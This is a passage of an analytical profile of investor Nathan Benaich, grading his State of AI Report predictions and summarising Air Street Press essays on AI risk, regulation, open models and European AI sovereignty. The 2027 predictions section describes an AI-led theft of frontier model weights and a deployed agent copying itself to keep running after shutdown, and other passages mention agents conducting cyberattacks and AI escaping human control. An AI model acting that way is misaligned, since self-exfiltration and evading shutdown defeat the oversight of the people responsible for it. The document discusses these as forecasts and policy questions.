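Of the seven predictions labelled "Policy", three were hits, three were partial hits and one was a miss. The clearest hit is from 2023, when Benaich predicted that the American or British competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and both did. He was also right that global governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments that year, although this was one of the safer predictions.

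For 2025, Benaich predicted that frontier labs would meaningfully change how they collect data once lawsuits began reaching trial. He counted this as a hit because of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid partnerships with publishers and other content owners. But a settlement compensates people for past conduct and need not change a company's practices. The partnerships also weren't a new practice, since Benaich had used OpenAI's deal with Shutterstock as evidence for a 2022 prediction.

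The incorrect prediction, made in 2022, was that an elected politician in the UK, US or EU would back a proposal to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI) labs like biosafety labs. Calls for regulation increased, but Benaich found no politician who supported that approach.

The partial grade for the EU AI Act prediction is hard to dispute because the prediction was so vague. It was that early implementation would be "softer than anticipated", and the European Commission did phase in obligations and start with a voluntary code for general-purpose models. The partial grade for the 2023 prediction that a generative AI media company would be investigated over the 2024 US election is harder to defend. Benaich gave it less than four weeks before the vote, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time". The prediction either had failed or was still open, and neither fits his definition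 of a partial.

The third partial went to a 2025 prediction that Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order that December, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and did not ban them. It also exempted state laws on child safety, data centre permits and government procurement. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, written before the grading, said that lower-court injunctions might justify a partial, but that if the lawsuits did not reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". Benaich found no Supreme Court ruling and mentioned no injunctions, yet he gave the prediction a partial.

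### A change of wording

In the 2023 deck, Benaich predicted that a large AI company, such as OpenAI, would acquire a company that makes chips for inference (running trained models). The State of AI Report scorecard words the prediction as "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 deck broadened it. Benaich graded it a hit because Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and the big cloud companies were building their own chips, though neither is an acquisition. The change is disclosed, but it contradicts the accuracy page's claim that nobody edits the wording after publication.

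Two predictions from 2021 that were counted as hits also fell short of their wording. One required an image-recognition model to match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. Google's model reached 89.53% with about a fifth. The other was that models called transformers would help AI agents surpass human performance in large game environments. It was counted as a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction".

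Benaich explains on the 2023 edition's archive page that separate grades prevent the authors from "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". If these three predictions and the two safety hits were regraded as partials, the strict hit rate would be 41% and the half-credit rate 54%.

### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

One 2025 prediction was that local opposition to data centres would spread widely across the United States and sway some of the 2026 midterm and governors' elections. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so they can affect household bills and local supplies. Benaich cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. According to the tracking project Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects between April and June, worth nearly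 $68 billion in planned investment.

Benaich graded the prediction a partial in October because the elections were still a month away. *The Calls We Got Right* lists it first anyway, and discloses the grade.

In November, Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres did very well. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, and that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until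 the legislature could pass restrictions. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centres, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026).

It is harder to show that the issue decided any of these races. Data centres were not a top issue for most voters, and candidates often raised them as part of a wider argument about the cost of living. Since 32 of the 34 winners favour stricter rules, many of the losers probably did too. Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner of Texas, said his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory, but he is not a neutral judge. There is better evidence that the issue changed campaigns. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium and then backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

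State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, written before the election, would count an advertisement, a candidate's platform or a post-election analysis as evidence if it showed that a project had "materially shaped" a race. The prediction now looks like a hit by that test, although its original wording required more. Upgrading it to a hit would raise the strict hit rate to 49% and the half-credit rate to 58%.

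Opponents of data centres may win elections and still fail to stop construction. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected an Amazon-linked data centre in August 2025, but the project went ahead through the county, with a state utility approval.

### Predictions for 2027

The 2026 edition has nine predictions for the following year. One is that Visa or Mastercard will decide who is liable for purchases made by consumers' AI agents, and another is that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from these agents. A third is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given the same time and computing power. Readers can vote on all nine on the report's website, and the votes may eventually allow another comparison with a crowd.

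Three predictions are about safety. The first is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. Weights are the trained parameters, and a thief who had all of them could run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. The Hugging Face breach does not fit because the company is not a leading developer of closed models. The threshold is clear, since stealing only part of a model would not count. Grading may still be difficult because a lab might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet, and investigators would have to establish that AI had led the attack.

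The second is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance shuts down. The word "deployed" seems to exclude experiments. But an agent is often a fairly small program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers, and the prediction doesn't specify whether copying that program is enough. The company could stop such a copy by cutting off its access to the model. An agent that also copied the model's weights and found computers to run them on would be much harder to stop.

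The third prediction is that American AI labs will officially launch "frontier cyberdefense products" to help others resist attacks by frontier AI. It follows from the Hugging Face breach, when safeguards on commercial models hindered the company's investigation. Benaich argues that labs should make defensive tools reliably available to their customers, and he doesn't "see any other way around this". This is probably the easiest of the three predictions to fulfil, because the labs can choose to launch such products and Benaich does not define what makes one "frontier".

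The last prediction is just "AGI 2027". The 2023 deck defined AGI as future machines that could match, and then surpass, human mental abilities in all economically valuable work, but the prediction does not refer to that definition or to any test. It could mean that AGI will exist, that a lab will announce it, or that most experts will accept the announcement. The deadline is also unclear, because the authors usually grade their predictions in October, when 2027 will have almost three months left.

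## What does Benaich argue about AI risk, regulation and national policy?

Benaich sets out his political views mainly in essays, most of them at Air Street Press. The essays that carry his name or use "I" are clearly his own. Others use "we" and name no author. As the firm's founder he presumably agrees with them, but Alex Chalmers or another colleague may have written them.

### Is AI still an existential risk?

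*Vibe shifts*, an unsigned Air Street Press essay from January 2025, tried to explain why the argument over existential risk had cooled since 2023. One reason it gave was that safety campaigners had got much of what they wanted. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were letting the British institute, which the essay called "genuinely world-leading", or its American counterpart test their most powerful models before release. The labs were also publishing a lot of safety research, though the essay said many of the eye-catching results needed convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat in the real world. It added that the harms people had predicted had not happened. Deepfakes had not ruined elections, AI-assisted biological attacks remained hypothetical, and AI agents were "too brittle" for the more sophisticated kinds of misuse.

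The rest of the explanation is about incentives. AI companies needed revenue, they had seen from strict bills how regulation might burden them, and with Donald Trump returning to office they did not want to look opposed to American technology. These are good reasons for companies to talk less about a danger, but they have no bearing on how big it is. Air Street Press asks in the essay's subtitle whether AI is still an existential risk but never quite answers. It cites Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that holds for AI, people may be underestimating its long-run dangers too.

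Air Street Press also rejected the theory that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to win rules that would crush smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture. It argued that if this were the plan, big technology companies would have supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have hurt their open-source competitors. Instead, they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. This is decent evidence about one bill, but a company could still want a different rule that it had helped to write. Air Street Press had been less charitable a year earlier, writing in its February 2024 case for open-source AI that if a few companies controlled the best models, safety might be the rationale but rent-seeking would be the reason.

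The premise about agents was outdated within two years. Benaich reports in the 2026 edition that agents carried out the Hugging Face attack and helped the group in Yemen with its weapons software. The premise about contrived research has held up better, since the Hugging Face attack began in an artificial test, though its victim was a real company. On government testing, Benaich wrote in October 2025 that the international network of safety institutes had collapsed.

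People who take existential risk seriously could reject the conclusion even if every premise had held. They are mostly worried about systems far more capable than those of 2024, so a quiet 2024 is weak evidence against their view. Researchers contrive tests to find dangerous behaviour before it appears in ordinary use, and something that happens once in ten thousand trials will happen often in a product with millions of users. But this reply can excuse any number of failed warnings unless its supporters also say what they expect to see, and by when.

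### Biological weapons

In an unsigned essay from December 2024, Air Street Press argued that chatbots added little to the danger of biological weapons, because anyone with the skills and equipment to make one could find the instructions elsewhere. It said that to change its mind, research would have to show that access to a laboratory is not a real barrier (or that models reduce the need for one), and that models can help someone solve problems while following a recipe. Research would also have to establish whether this would make attackers more inclined to choose biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from the same month, likewise found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative.

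The essay overstated its case when it said that neither OpenAI nor RAND had found any increase in risk compared with internet access. Benaich's 2024 deck, published two months earlier, had reported small gains in OpenAI's study. Later evidence also bears on the second condition. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, human experts scored 22% in their own specialties and the best models scored about 45%. However, a written test does not directly measure whether a model can help a novice do laboratory work.

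The firm worried more about biological design tools, models that learn from biological data and can design proteins. These tools need much less computing power than a frontier chatbot. The largest version of one of them, ESM3, has 98 billion parameters but only slightly outperformed a predecessor with 650 million on some tasks. A law that applies above a computing threshold would therefore miss many of these tools. The concern about them looks well founded, because researchers have since used off-the-shelf design tools to alter the poison ricin so that standard screening of DNA orders missed it, although they only predicted that the altered versions would work.

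Air Street Press also thought that states were more likely than terrorists to succeed with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had land, fermenters and a trained biologist, but still failed to make usable anthrax or botulinum toxin. The firm wanted policymakers to discuss specific safeguards and saw no reason to slow down AI research in biology. It disclosed that it invests in that research, naming Profluent among the companies it had experience with and inviting biodefence start-ups to get in touch.

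### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the model down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk.

The firm's Air Street Press published *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* in June 2024, again without a named author. The firm objected to the bill's scope, which at that point included models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that performed as well as one of that size. If somebody trained a huge model badly, a much smaller one might match it and fall under the law. The firm also objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse, which is especially hard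 to prevent once anyone can download a model. And it thought developers could not prove that a model would never make a catastrophe easier to cause, a standard that "search engines and many well-stocked libraries would struggle to meet".

By "avoidable", the firm meant that the bill's opponents had fought it badly. They argued among themselves on X while safety groups wrote proposals and built think tanks. The firm called regulatory capture a "loser" argument, too complicated for busy politicians and insulting to the regulators it was supposed to persuade. It also pointed out a flaw in the popular claim that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, noting that they already regulate radio frequencies and engines directly. It advised opponents to treat safety advocates as acting in good faith, collect evidence from founders, and propose alternative laws. This advice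 is sensible, but the firm had ignored it in February, when it accused parts of the safety field of abandoning genuine inquiry for activism.

Wiener answered that the bill would require the largest developers to carry out safety tests they had already promised. Supporters also amended it. The version the legislature passed in August dropped the performance comparison and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. It required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing proof, and they no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside their control. These changes addressed much of the firm's criticism, though a company that released a large open-weight model could still have been liable if it had been careless.

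Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it judged models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The firm had also called computing power a poor measure, but Newsom's objection supports regulating more models, which Air Street Press did not want.

### Open models, the EU AI Act and copyright

The firm made its fullest argument against restricting models in its February 2024 essay on open source. It argued that AI advanced because researchers shared their methods and code, and that a start-up running an open model does not have to worry about a supplier raising prices or changing the product overnight. It added that outside researchers can study an open model for safety problems. Air Street Press put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and said nobody had shown that compressing public knowledge into a model was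 uniquely dangerous.

That last argument is strongest for a model that only answers questions. An open model that can act as an agent does more than a library, and nobody can recall it once its developer has released it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that making one takes little money or expertise. But Hugging Face's staff needed an open-weight model to investigate the break-in. In July 2026, 35 companies including Microsoft and Palantir warned Washington against over-restricting open source, Tech Policy Press reported. Air Street gains from lax rules on open models, because its portfolio company Poolside releases model weights and many start-ups build on open models.

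Max Cutler, an independent writer, wrote Air Street Press's longest piece on the EU AI Act in May 2025, and Benaich edited it. Cutler argued that the Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, would be out of date before it took full effect, since some public bodies have until August 2030 to comply. He quoted a Berlin consultant who said that about 60% of the AI prototypes his agency built for medium-sized German firms had stayed in the lab because of legal uncertainty. Cutler also complained that researchers could wait six months for time on Europe's public supercomputers. A doctoral student replied in the comments that the paperwork had taken a couple of hours and approval two weeks.

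Benaich's own view of the Act is milder. In June 2026, he wrote that Europe was right to want to govern AI but had spent far too little on building it. He had also predicted a soft start for the Act, and graded that prediction partly correct.

Air Street was more conciliatory on copyright than many technology investors. In July 2024 Air Street Press published an essay by two unnamed authors. They took no position on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, but thought the industry would probably lose the fight in court, in politics or both. They recommended licensing deals or revenue sharing. Their examples included Napster, which record labels sued into closure and then refused to deal with, and YouTube, which avoided most of its legal trouble by letting copyright owners take the advertising money. Following this advice would raise costs, at least in the short run, for companies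 like Black Forest Labs, which Air Street part-owns. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors suggests that the essay was right about the risk.

### Britain and the university spinout campaign

Benaich has taken part directly in British policy debates. In 2023, in Air Street Press' *A New National Purpose*, he praised a Tony Blair Institute report for its bold plans for research spending and its criticism of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. In a more detailed essay that summer, written in the firm's voice, Air Street Press complained that politicians expected AI to repair public services for free. It argued that a planned national cluster of 3,000 chips would still leave Britain behind where most corporate labs already were, and that health start-ups had no central way to sell to the NHS and had to persuade hospital trusts one at a time.

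The complaint about money soon looked justified. Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives* reported in August 2024 that the new government had cancelled two programmes, one of them an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government revived the Edinburgh project the following year. More public computing and easier procurement would help researchers and patients, but also Air Street, whose companies sell software and weapons to the kinds of institutions targeted for reform in the essay.

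His clearest success is in university spinouts, companies that academics start to commercialise their research. British universities often took a large share of these companies in return for the intellectual property. In 2021 Benaich launched Spinout.fyi, an open database in which founders reported the terms they were given. A first-person essay in Air Street Press described predatory terms, slow negotiations and a secretive process. In November 2023 the government accepted an independent review's recommendations, which Benaich said included many of his own.

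Science|Business' *UK universities to take lower stakes in spin-outs following independent review* (2023) said that Benaich "led the charge" and that investors and founders saw the review as a victory. Universities were also pleased. The review recommended that they start from a share of 10% to 25%, a range taken from a guide that university technology offices had written with investors and lawyers. It rejected the claim that universities were cashing in, and found that a growing number offered terms comparable to those at leading American institutions.

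A year later, 49 institutions had adopted the guide, according to Global Venturing. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the average university stake fell from 22% in 2023 to 16% in 2024. Times Higher Education's *UK university spin-out activity ‘growing beyond golden triangle’* (2026) reported that stakes had reached their lowest level in a decade. The campaign probably contributed, but universities were also competing for investors. Early investors like Air Street benefit directly from smaller university stakes. If a university takes 10% instead of 25%, everyone else shares 90% of the company instead of 75%, which is a fifth more.

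### Can Europe rent its AI?

In June 2025, Benaich (2025) argued in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* that owning a model is mostly symbolic for governments. He wrote that rivals overtake any model within months, as China's DeepSeek had overtaken France's Mistral, and that a national model still runs on American chips and software. He advised countries to stop chasing "hero models" and invest instead in expert data, security, open-source tools and "good enough" alternatives to NVIDIA's chips.

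A year later, Benaich wanted Europe to have its own model. He wrote Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* a week after a US directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. According to the essay, officials had acted on a claim, which Anthropic disputed, that users could get round Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Benaich argued that European hospitals, banks and defence ministries were renting AI from a provider that could cut them off overnight.

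Benaich argued in October that a domestic data centre gives a country no control over the models inside it. The data centre supplies power and chips, but the model belongs to the company that developed it, which must obey its own government. If a French hospital uses an American model in a data centre outside Paris, the US government can still order the American company to withdraw the model.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Chips that Europe has already bought would keep working for at least some years after an export ban, while access to a rented model can end the same day. Owning a model therefore protects Europe against a sudden cutoff, but it would still depend on foreign chips, as Benaich described in 2025. Still, he said in 2025 that leverage did not lie in "model authorship", and by 2026 he thought it partly did.

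Benaich does not expect Europe to match American spending. The EU's plan for large AI data centres seeks up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion in private money, a small fraction of what the big American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. He wants Europe to have a model good enough to keep essential services running through a cutoff, so that it has an alternative when it negotiates. He also wants governments to become demanding early customers, companies to own models and computing power where it matters, and universities to let go of more research. Europe could also bargain with land and electricity for data centres, if it can fix its energy prices and planning rules.

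Benaich has not published a cost for any of this. He also says in the June essay that AI is starting to improve itself and that the leaders' advantage will compound, which is a problem for his own proposal. A second-best European model could still read hospital scans, but it would lose value as a bargaining chip every year. Some economists, including Luis Garicano, think Europe should give up on the frontier and concentrate on using AI widely. Lawfare calls this economically rational but notes that it leaves Europe with no fallback if its access is cut off, which is the case Benaich cares about most.

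European governments that followed his advice might well buy from companies he partly owns, such as Black Forest Labs and Delian. The essay mentions his decade as an investor but none of his holdings.

### Benaich and Hogarth

Ian Hogarth, his co-author until 2022, has gone further on existential risk. In April 2023 Hogarth warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI", a superintelligent machine that develops by itself and could escape human control. He wanted governments to slow the race down. That summer the British government put him in charge of its new £100 million AI taskforce, which was modelled on the Covid vaccine taskforce, according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*. The taskforce was the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth described it as a start-up inside government and hired researchers to test frontier models. The law firm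 Allen & Overy noted that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave the state the main responsibility for testing, so that companies would not assess their own models.

Benaich and Hogarth agree on much. Their joint reports said that too few people worked on safety, and Benaich's firm has praised the institute that Hogarth built. Both dislike leaving decisions about AI to a few private companies. Hogarth predicted in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that states would compete for control of AI. Like Benaich, he regretted Google's purchase of DeepMind.

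Hogarth and Benaich differ on which danger comes first. Hogarth's article was about what the labs might build. Benaich wrote in 2026 that losing control of AI was a real question, but that losing access to it was the neglected one. His firm called pausing AI "ludicrously extreme" in 2024. When the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026, Benaich did not say whether he supported it. He does not seem to have replied publicly to Hogarth's article or estimated the chance of a catastrophe. Nor has he explained how a slowdown would work if Europe took his advice and built frontier models too, since any agreement would then need more signatories and inspectors.
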